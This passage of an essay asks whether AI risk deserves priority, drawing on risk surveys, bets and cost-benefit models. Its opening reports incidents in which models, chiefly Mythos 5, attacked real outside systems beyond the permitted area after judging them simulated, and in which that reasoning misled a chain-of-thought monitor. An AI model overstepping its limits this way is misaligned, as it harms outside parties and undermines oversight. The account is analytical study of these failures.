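In one experiment, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as real. It could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but not while it was working on the task.

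The researchers also restarted the model from points in the middle of the incident and changed what it saw. At one of these points, stronger hints that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model carried on in about 45% of runs either way. When told outright that the system was live on the public internet, the model never continued by the same route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

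A reminder to leave all other systems alone stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more steps since. Anthropic suspects that the model keeps doing something because it has already been doing it. This gives little support to Caplan's hope that AI would be less prone to human error in a crisis, because people also find it hard to abandon a plan they have started. Mythos 5 was even less ready to abandon its plan when the evidence against it was strong but not conclusive.

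Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. Neither requires malice, and neither came from a government that wanted a harmful AI, so the incidents are evidence against the word "only" in Caplan's claim. They are weaker evidence about how models behave in ordinary use, because someone had told these models to attack something.

Some of the models behaved better. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised its target was real, although this may have been luck, since the model usually kept going when researchers reran the episode. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems only after trying and failing to abandon the task. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

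### How often AI misbehaves

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what its models wrote and did, for other incidents and found none of similar severity. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. But few of the models in those transcripts had any opportunity to attack an outside system. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Anthropic thought Claude might have reached the internet. These included six of the seven runs, or about one in 23,500.

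Researchers then built an artificial version of the situation, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%.

One in 69 million and 80% are both fair estimates of how often an AI behaves harmfully. The first is an average over everything Anthropic's search covered, and the second is the rate for the worst model in a situation that researchers designed to bring out the problem. Anyone estimating the danger from future AI has to judge how often such situations will arise and who will be monitoring the AI when they do.

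The 30% figure for the newer models is also hard to interpret. They took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test. Perhaps they would have stopped if the systems had been real. But Mythos 5 had also written that its surroundings were simulated when they were real.

Anthropic had no warning of misbehaviour this serious from its pre-release tests. Some of its monitors would have caught the incidents, including monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, and it used language models to classify much of the evidence. It has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

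The incidents make it hard to deny that AI has a non-trivial chance of harming somebody without anyone intending it. They are much weaker evidence for a non-trivial chance of catastrophe, because each involved a single copy of a model and did little damage. They also don't settle whether future models will seek power for themselves. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated the chance that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. The median researcher gave less than an even chance to only one trait, taking actions to attain power.

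### Asking AI researchers about extinction

The same survey is the best-known source of figures on extinction. Grace and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part in October 2023. Some of the participants estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%.

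A minority gave very high figures, which raised the average answer to 16.2%. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% but the average is 14%. A newspaper could truthfully report either the median or the average as what researchers think.

The answers also depended on the wording. When Grace and colleagues asked another group about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, the median was higher, at 10%, even though this is only one of the ways AI could lead to extinction and so can't be more likely than all of them together. Part of the difference may be because different people answered the two questions, but mentioning a specific cause also often makes a disaster easier to imagine.

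Some critics suspect that worried people were more likely to answer the survey. Grace, in *FAQ*, a later defence of the survey's methods, replies that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. The median was also 5% among those who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so a large number of committed pessimists can't have produced the overall median. About 15% of the people invited took part, and the rest could still have different views.

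A self-selected audience can give a very different result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave an average answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the event began. Self-selection may not explain the whole difference, because the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question and AI had advanced a good deal since 2023.

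O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They think such questions treat researchers as having privileged access to the future and hide their uncertainty. In the summer of 2024, they instead asked researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. Of the 4,260 people in their final sample, 3,718 answered in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with about 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation. A further 4% named alignment and control.

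These results don't contradict the earlier ones. A researcher can think that extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. But 5% is an enormous probability for the death of everyone, and we might expect a person who really believed it to mention it. Perhaps many of the researchers in the 2023 survey did not hold their figures very firmly. O'Donovan and colleagues also had a lower response rate, about 4% counting only the answers they analysed.

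*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question. The models learned from much the same human writing and might mostly reflect what people have published about the risk, so it would be a mistake to treat them as 241 more experts.

### Expert panels and superforecasters

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates from 272 experts consulted in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants give estimates anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. For 18 of the 24 kinds of risk considered, the experts' average estimate was at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took additional precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with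 dangerous capabilities.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives much lower figures. The institute surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between May 19 and June 10, 2026. In a rapid-progress scenario, where AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert gives a 1% chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. In a slow-progress scenario, where AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, the figures are 0.08%, 1% and 2%.

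The groups disagree mostly because they define a catastrophe differently. The Forecasting Research Institute requires the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people, or over 800 million, within five years. Saeri and colleagues require any of a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion (less than Hurricane Katrina cost), or severe damage to democracy or privacy across a whole civilisation. They acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equally serious. Their category of dangerous capabilities includes people misusing AI as well as AI acting against its makers' wishes.

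The Forecasting Research Institute asked separately about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. The table lists these forecasts with some older ones, starting with the most severe outcome. All figures are medians except the Delphi panel's, which is an average.

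| Who answered | What AI would have to cause | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| AI experts, 2026 | Death of over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
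| Delphi panel, 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5%, from dangerous capabilities |
| AI experts, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 70% |

Nearly everyone in the table would accept 1′ if "dangerous" means able to kill 50 people. If it means able to kill everyone, most of the AI experts would accept 1′ but the typical superforecaster of 2022 would not, at least with a threshold of 1%.

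Superforecasters thought a smaller disaster was slightly more likely than experts did, so they don't think AI is harmless, but they doubt that the harm would keep growing. The superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's premises in 2023 followed the same pattern.

### Why the groups differ

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to discuss their reasons, in what it calls an "adversarial collaboration". Afterwards, their estimates were still far apart. The worried participants, all experts in a relevant field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

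Different expectations about the speed of AI progress can't explain most of the gap between 20% and 0.12%, which is a factor of more than 160. In the 2026 survey, the experts' estimate for 2100 was only five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. The experts and superforecasters of 2026 gave another reason in their written comments. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, and others were less confident of this.

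Selection also matters, because people who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to make a career of studying the danger. A panel of specialists will probably overrepresent them. Superforecasters built their records on questions whose answers could be checked fairly soon. They may have learned the useful lesson that dramatic predictions tend to fail, but few of those questions were about an unprecedented technology.

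The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasting accuracy of 169 people who took part in a 2022 tournament. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, so the results give no reason to prefer either group's view of extinction. Even if one group had done clearly better on these short-term questions, it might not be any better at questions about 2100.

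All these surveys also took place before the companies disclosed the incidents of summer 2026, so opinion may have shifted since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35% of researchers told Grace and colleagues that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. The comparison is only suggestive because the questions differ, and researchers can want to slow down for reasons other than the risk of extinction.

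Several prominent people in AI safety have given much higher estimates than the typical researcher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of them. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, thinks the chance of extinction within a decade is greater than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, has put the risk at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

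These people know the technology well, and some can see systems that outsiders can't. They aren't a random sample, though, and averaging their figures would make no sense. Christiano gave no figure, and Williams described what happens if governments and companies do nothing, which is the first of the two senses of "by default". Someone could agree with Williams and still give a low overall probability because they expect a slowdown.

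### Bets on the end of the world

Survey respondents lose nothing by answering badly, so an economist might prefer to know what people would bet. Under the 2017 bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky, Caplan's $100 becomes $200 after inflation if the world survives until 2030. That is a return of about 5.5% a year over 13 years, so Caplan could treat the bet as an unusually good savings account.

For this reason, it is very weak evidence of how likely Caplan thought doom was. If he was certain the world would survive, he expected to earn 5.5% a year after inflation. If he thought there was a 10% chance of doom, the expected repayment was $180, a return of 4.6% a year. Both are much better than a safe investment that pays 2%, so an optimist and a moderately worried person would have had the same reason to accept.

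The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since the end of the world would cancel his mortgage too. He suggested that the bet's point was to put two well-known people on record. Another reader reminded Caplan that Yudkowsky might not pay. A lender who saw a 5% chance of default would expect to lose as much as one who saw a 5% chance of doom.

The detailed terms also favour Caplan. He wins if any biological human beings are still alive on the Earth's surface, so an AI could kill 99% of humanity and Yudkowsky would still owe him $200. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control. The bet therefore excludes the kind of danger that made him accept 1′, people deliberately using AI to do harm.

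A commenter on Caplan's post described an older, more informative bet with Yudkowsky. The commenter paid him $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky will pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates a misaligned superintelligence and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if the chance of that combination is 1%. If he accepted for the money, he must have thought either that nobody was likely to build such a machine or that it would almost certainly be fatal, and his other writings leave little doubt that he thought the latter. But people sometimes accept bad odds on $10 to make a point.

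Caplan made a second bet in 2026, with Greg Colburn. If the world survives, it will double Caplan's $250 in less than four years, compared with 13 years for his 2017 bet with Yudkowsky. That is a return of at least 19% a year, so Colburn is in effect borrowing at roughly credit card rates. If he could otherwise have borrowed at 2% above inflation, he can expect to gain financially only if he thinks the chance of doom by 2030 is above about 46%. The equivalent figure for Yudkowsky was about 35% over 13 years.

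Colburn's willingness to bet is therefore better evidence of real pessimism than Yudkowsky's was, especially since Yudkowsky was partly joking. But $250 is still a small price for publicity. Caplan's side of the bet has become even weaker evidence of what he believes, because he would profit on average even if he thought the chance of doom by 2030 was 40%.

Caplan adds that he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last few years, which he thinks they obviously would do if they took their own views seriously. That follows only for people who think extinction is both very likely and very near. A 10% chance of extinction over a decade, the lowest figure consistent with Hubinger's statement, is about 1% a year. For someone who cares only about money, that makes a loan more attractive by about as much as cutting the interest rate by one percentage point.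 Few people would borrow all they could because of that, and anyone who did would have a 90% chance of having to repay the loan.

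## What turns a non-trivial chance into a priority

Caplan accepted that AI has a non-trivial chance of being dangerous but didn't think the problem was critical. These views are consistent because a priority is a problem that deserves resources ahead of their other uses. A homeowner may have a leaking roof and a 1% chance of being burgled this year. To decide which to deal with first, the homeowner has to know what a roofer and an alarm would cost and how much good each would do.

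### The value of an effort

The comparison starts from a simple formula:

value of an effort = probability of the harm × size of the harm × fraction of the risk that the effort removes

An effort is worth making if its benefits outweigh the money and time it takes. It is a priority only if it also does more good than the best alternative use of that money and time.

Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the United States, which has about 330 million people. American government agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to save one life on average. At that value, the 1% chance is an expected loss of $33 trillion, roughly what the American economy produces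 in a year. A $100 billion programme would break even if it lowered the risk from 1% to about 0.997%.

The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Share of the risk the programme must remove to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| A life is worth $7 million | 0.43% |
| A life is worth $16.5 million | 0.18% |
| The chance of death is 0.1% | 3% |
| The chance of death is 10% | 0.03% |
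| The programme costs $1 trillion | 3% |
| All 8.2 billion people in the world count, at $10 million each | 0.012% |

Varying the value of a life within the US Department of Transportation's range of $7 million to $16.5 million makes little difference. The chance of death matters more, because the estimates of the most worried and most sceptical forecasters differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

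But the result depends most of all on how much of the risk the programme would remove. Few people put the chance of disaster at zero, but a research programme could easily achieve nothing, which would make it worthless even if the chance of disaster was 50%. It could also make things worse, for example if a method for controlling AI made AI more useful and led companies to release more powerful systems sooner.

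Breaking even is also a low standard. If the government could get $500 billion in benefits by spending the same $100 billion on something else, the AI programme would have to remove about 1.5% of the risk to do as well.

### Who is choosing

A purely selfish person has almost no reason to pay for AI safety. If someone gives $1,000 to a programme whose benefits exactly equal its cost, 330 million Americans share a $1,000 gain, and the donor gets about 0.0003 cents of it. National defence has the same problem, which is why countries pay for it through taxes. People who care about others have more reason to help, but how they can best help depends on their skills. A gifted virologist would probably do more good by preventing pandemics, even if AI were the bigger danger.

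A charity that can spend its money anywhere in the world faces a harder test than a government. GiveWell estimates that its best charities can save a life for roughly $5,000, so a $5 million grant to them would save about 1,000 people. A 1% chance that everyone in the world dies is an expected loss of 82 million lives. A $5 million grant for AI safety would have to reduce that risk by about one part in 82,000 to save as many people on average. For the American government, the same grant would break even if it reduced the risk by only about one part in 6.6 million, because the government pays up to $10 million to save a life. AI safety could therefore be worth funding with taxes even if donations would do more good elsewhere.

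Governments usually count only the benefits to their own citizens, so they undervalue measures that also protect people in other countries. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, give the example of a $1 trillion programme that would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over ten years. On their cautious assumptions, the programme would cost the United States more than it was worth to Americans, but a group of countries could share the cost and all benefit. The programme would clearly be worth funding for humanity as a whole, but nobody is in a position to make that decision on everyone's behalf.

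### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists often compare problems by their scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale is the expected harm, which combines the first two terms of the formula. Tractability is how much of the harm a given amount of extra work would prevent. Neglectedness is how little work others already do on the problem, and it matters because the first people to work on a problem can usually take the best opportunities.

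A danger can be very likely and still be too small to be a priority. The median AI expert gave a 62% chance to the smaller disaster, which would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. If the harm were limited to $100 billion, the expected loss would be $62 billion, so a $100 billion programme would waste money even if it removed the whole risk.

The death of the Sun is certain and would kill anyone still living on Earth, but it fails on tractability because nothing anyone does this century will make much difference to it. Large asteroids are a less extreme case that fails on neglectedness. Astronomers have already found nearly all the nearby ones more than a kilometre across, so another telescope to look for them would add little.

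These considerations affect each other. A problem may be neglected because others looked at it and found nothing useful to do. If a problem is so large that the whole world starts working on it, one more person may contribute very little.

### What a government might pay

Shulman and Thornley argue that the American government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes, even if it cares only about people living now. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and count only events that would kill at least 5 billion people. They start from Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years. Together these give a risk of at least 17% for the century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten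 years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, including new vaccines, a network for detecting dangerous microbes in waste water, arms control and AI safety research. They assume that these would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85% to 1.75%. That would save 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Even if the government paid the full cost at the start and the benefits came ten years later, they would still be worth $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that reduction, a higher value for each life and a lower discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

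The argument depends mostly on the estimated 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. To defend this figure, Shulman and Thornley ask us to imagine an enormous number of worlds that fit everything we know about our own, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This modest-sounding claim is a judgement, which they don't derive from what similar programmes have achieved.

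The figure also covers the whole package, in which most of the money would go to work on pandemics and at most $10 billion to AI safety. A package can pass the test even if one of its parts doesn't, so AI safety needs its own calculation. On the same cautious assumptions, and with Ord's estimate of the risk, spending $10 billion on AI safety would pay for itself if it removed about 0.15% of the risk from AI over the decade.

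The pandemic measures can pass a cost-benefit test without a forecast of an unprecedented disaster. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate, and a pandemic that bad has happened about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than Shulman and Thornley expect the measures to cost. Nobody can yet make a similar argument for AI safety from the record of past disasters.

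### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Jones (2025) considers AI alone and begins with a comparison to Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of people, so they might be willing to spend a similar amount to avoid an AI risk that is at least as large. Jones admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

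In the model, people choose how much of their income to spend on reducing a single risk of extinction, which comes at the end of ten years. The risk that remains is

(1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × (1 − ξ)^X

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove. X is total spending, measured in years of GDP, and ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove. In the main case, δ₀ is 1%, and φ and ξ are both one half. Spending one year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and no amount of spending could lower it below 0.5%.

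If a life is valued at $10 million, Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. The recommended spending falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is only 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn inputs, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. The average recommendation was 8.1% of GDP, but in about a third of the runs it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

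These answers are too high for the risks that Jones assumes. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of that a year for ten years comes to about $134,000 each. In return, everyone's chance of dying falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is worth $10 million. Jones seems to have mixed up the units. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but compares the value of a life with one year's consumption, which makes a life look ten times as valuable as it should.

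If we correct this and change nothing else, the first dollar spent in the main case brings about 42 cents in benefits, so the best amount to spend is nothing. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk is above about 2.4%. The best amount rises to about 8% of GDP a year at a risk of 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and to 15.8% at a risk of 10%.

The published version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), repeats the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases it considers. With the units corrected, spending that much would be justified only if the risk were higher, or the spending more effective, than the March 2025 draft usually assumes.

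### How much of the risk money can remove

The two studies give very different estimates of how much risk spending would remove. On the assumptions in Jones's main case, $100 billion would remove about 0.12% of the risk. If Shulman and Thornley's cautious figure applied equally to every part of their package, the same amount would remove about 1.35%. The programme in the worked example had to remove 0.3%, so it fails on Jones's assumptions and passes easily on Shulman and Thornley's. Neither study measured the effect of actual safety research.

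A newer model implies that safety research could do far more. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, imagines an AI company that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. If the company moves computing power from serving customers to safety research, mostly early on, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. But Gan assumes that safety research produces knowledge that makes AI less dangerous. The model can help decide who should pay for the research if it works, but it doesn't test whether the research works.

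Safety research has a mixed record with current systems. It had produced monitors that would have caught Anthropic's break-ins of 2026, but no test that predicted them. Research also reduces risk only if companies use it. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that industry insiders doubt whether the race between companies and countries can ever be compatible with safety. If they are right, research alone will reduce the risk less than its quality would suggest. Work on laws or international agreements might reduce it more, though the same doubts apply there, since governments are also competing.

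### Whether AI safety is still neglected

By one estimate, the world spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017. The main charitable funders gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals may count some money twice when one funder gives to another, and they leave out spending by governments and AI companies. More than half of the money expected in 2026 comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

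Fortune (2025) reports a tally by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of groups that warn of AI catastrophe. She found that a small circle of donors had given more than $1 billion for work on existential risk from AI by late 2025. Annual giving is now on a similar scale.

Whether this is a lot depends on the comparison. Donors are already spending faster than the $10 billion over ten years that Shulman and Thornley allowed for AI safety. But $1.8 billion is less than 0.01% of American GDP, and Mills puts the amount at stake in the AI race at $7 trillion.

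Spending in the field has grown about 200-fold since 2017. If the good an extra dollar does is inversely proportional to total spending, a dollar now does a two-hundredth as much good as it did then. The actual drop is probably smaller, because in 2017 researchers had to guess what dangerous AI would be like, and now they can run experiments on models that have broken into real companies. Still, someone who decided to donate because the field had almost no money should reconsider.

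Far more money may be coming. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it went public in November. The company plans to put 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit, which would be worth about $75 billion at that price, and its seven founders say they will give away shares worth $112 billion. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the Anthropic and OpenAI listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

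Much of this money will go to other causes. Pollard found that charities giving cash to poor households and others studying the welfare of wild animals are preparing for a share of it. Many of Anthropic's employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. Spending money well is also harder than raising it. A few years ago, only about 400 people worldwide were working directly on preventing an AI catastrophe, and training more takes time. If donations grow faster than the number of good researchers, an able person who joins the field could matter more than another large donation.

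The funding also depends on the success of the companies the researchers are supposed to check. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gives the example of Redwood Research, a non-profit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI asked Redwood to help investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American charity, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public.

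In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One commenter reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher. Another suggested that safety funding might be worth much less after such a crash. This makes sense if the companies crashed because AI had stopped improving, since the danger would probably be further off, but less sense if investors lost patience while AI kept improving.

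### Whether other problems should come first

Caplan compared dangerous AI with dangerous governments and found it no scarier. But an extra dollar may help more with one problem than with another that is equally frightening. Countries spend well over $2 trillion a year on their armed forces, partly to protect themselves from each other's governments, so another billion dollars would change little. Work on preventing dangerous AI gets far less. Caplan could answer that people know from centuries of experience that courts, elections and alliances often restrain bad governments, while nobody knows whether safety research will restrain a superintelligent machine. Whether the next dollar should go to AI safety therefore depends on whether the field is neglected enough to make up for being less tractable.

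Caplan's other suggestion, that AI might make nuclear politics a little safer, is more relevant to whether people should build AI than to whether they should make it safe. Suppose AI lowers the chance of nuclear war this century from 5% to 4% but adds a 1% chance of an equally bad catastrophe. The total danger stays about the same, so Caplan would be right not to worry about AI. But research that removed half of the new risk would still lower the total by half a percentage point, without reducing the benefit for nuclear politics. That benefit is also doubtful, since Shulman and Thornley's list of measures includes a promise by governments to keep AI out of the systems that control their nuclear weapons.

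Sasha Cooper thinks any uncertainty about alignment is a reason for some concern, but the more confident we are that AI will be aligned, the more we should favour other causes. The formula supports this. Suppose someone puts the risk from AI at 10% and finds AI safety five times as valuable as preventing pandemics. If they lower their estimate to 1% and change nothing else, preventing pandemics becomes twice as valuable as AI safety. In Gan's model too, the same kind of research reduces the risk by 24 percentage points when it starts at 75%, but by only 11 when it starts at 25%.

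Extreme pessimism can also favour other causes. If disaster is certain whatever anyone does, safety research is worth nothing, and people should spend their money on making the remaining years better. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is 50% and that work on the problem could lower it to 40% has a much better reason to do that work than someone who puts the chance at 99% and sees no way to lower it.

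Other critics, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, think AI's existing harms should come first. They point to misinformation, biased decisions and the loss of privacy. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) describe this reasoning as the "Distraction Argument". According to this argument, talk of extinction distracts people from present harm because it adds to the hype and investment around AI, lets technology executives dominate the debate while asking to regulate themselves, and leads companies and politicians to concentrate on future systems.

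Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction has these effects. The simplest explanation for the almost eightfold growth of investment in generative AI in a year, to $25.2 billion, is that ChatGPT impressed people. Executives signed a well-known statement about the risk of extinction, but so did many academics and others with no AI products to sell. Extra investment in AI could also pay for work on both present and future harms.

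These replies weaken the claim that one concern crowds out the other, but they don't show which should get the next dollar. Present harms have some advantages here, because people know they are happening and can measure whether a remedy works. Suppose a $10 million audit stops a biased program from wrongly refusing $30 million in benefits. To do as much good, $10 million of safety research would have to remove only about one millionth of a 1% risk that every American dies, but nobody could ever check whether it had.

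Some work helps with both present and future harms from AI. A monitor that stops an AI agent from stealing a customer's data today might also help stop a more dangerous agent later. Efforts to address the two compete most directly for things money can't easily buy, such as legislative time. A long debate about superintelligence may leave a legislature no time to pass a privacy law.

### Counting future generations

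The American calculations above mostly count people alive now. Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. If a hundred more generations of the same size would otherwise follow, and their lives count as much as ours, the expected loss is about a hundred times as large. The $100 billion programme in the worked example would then break even if it removed 0.003% of the risk. In Jones's model, counting one future population the size of today's raises the recommended spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. With the units corrected, recommended spending rises from zero to about 5%.

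This greatly strengthens the case for AI safety over malaria, which will not end humanity. It also changes how AI compares with other global catastrophes. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at 5%, but the chance of one that permanently destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1%. His estimate for a permanent catastrophe from AI is 10%. Such a catastrophe therefore looks about twice as likely as a full-scale nuclear war, but a hundred times as likely as a nuclear war that does permanent damage, which is the relevant comparison if we care only about the long-term future.

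Thorstad notes that some philosophers deny that creating a happy person makes the world better. Others fear that our descendants might suffer, or think that wiser beings might replace us. Someone who holds one of these views can still want to prevent AI from killing people alive today, but wouldn't add the loss of future generations to the stakes.

Shulman and Thornley think that appealing to future generations would justify more than a democracy would accept. If extinction would be an overwhelming loss, a government should accept enormous costs for very small reductions in risk. It might cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Voters would soon remove a government that did this. Shulman and Thornley would rather governments fund every measure that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, along with a few refuges if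 voters are willing to pay for them. They argue that this would reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much.

A private donor can set priorities without voters' approval. If the donor values future people as much as present ones and expects trillions of them, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk could be worth more than meeting any present need.

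## Whether very small or unreliable probabilities are enough

If trillions of future lives are at stake, the probability of disaster might hardly matter. Even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of disaster produces a large expected loss if it threatens enough lives. Caplan complained that Yudkowsky had shown only that AI could be dangerous, but with stakes this high, that might be enough.

### Pascal's mugging

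Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, shows where this reasoning leads. An unarmed mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic powers to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will keep this promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so the expected gain is 100 happy days. The money in the wallet is worth only one happy day to him. Because Pascal always maximises expected value, he hands over the wallet.

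Yudkowsky invented the problem in 2007. In his version, according to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people.

If every possibility counts and the stakes have no limit, a less believable claim can outweigh a more believable one by raising the stakes enough. If Pascal found a second mugger a thousand times less believable than the first, the second could still make an offer with a higher expected value by promising two thousand times as many days. The same reasoning can be used against AI safety research. Someone could claim that the research will provoke an unknown being into torturing 10^100 people, and nobody could prove that this was impossible.

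Pascal gives a better answer earlier in the dialogue. He thinks the mugger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning with ten times the money, but a much lower chance of returning with 2,000 times as much, because the mugger probably doesn't have that much. If the chance always falls at least as fast as the promise grows, a bigger promise never makes the deal more attractive. The mugger avoids this problem by asking how likely he is to keep any promise, however generous, and Pascal makes the mistake of giving a single number.

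*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) replaces the magic with published research. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. If a billion people are alive at any time and each lives for a century, ten quadrillion people will live in the future. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a quadrillion would save ten lives on average, so someone who simply maximises expected value should prefer it to saving nine people for certain.

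### The cost of ignoring tiny probabilities

The obvious replies, ignoring very small probabilities or limiting how much any outcome can matter, are both harder to defend than they seem.

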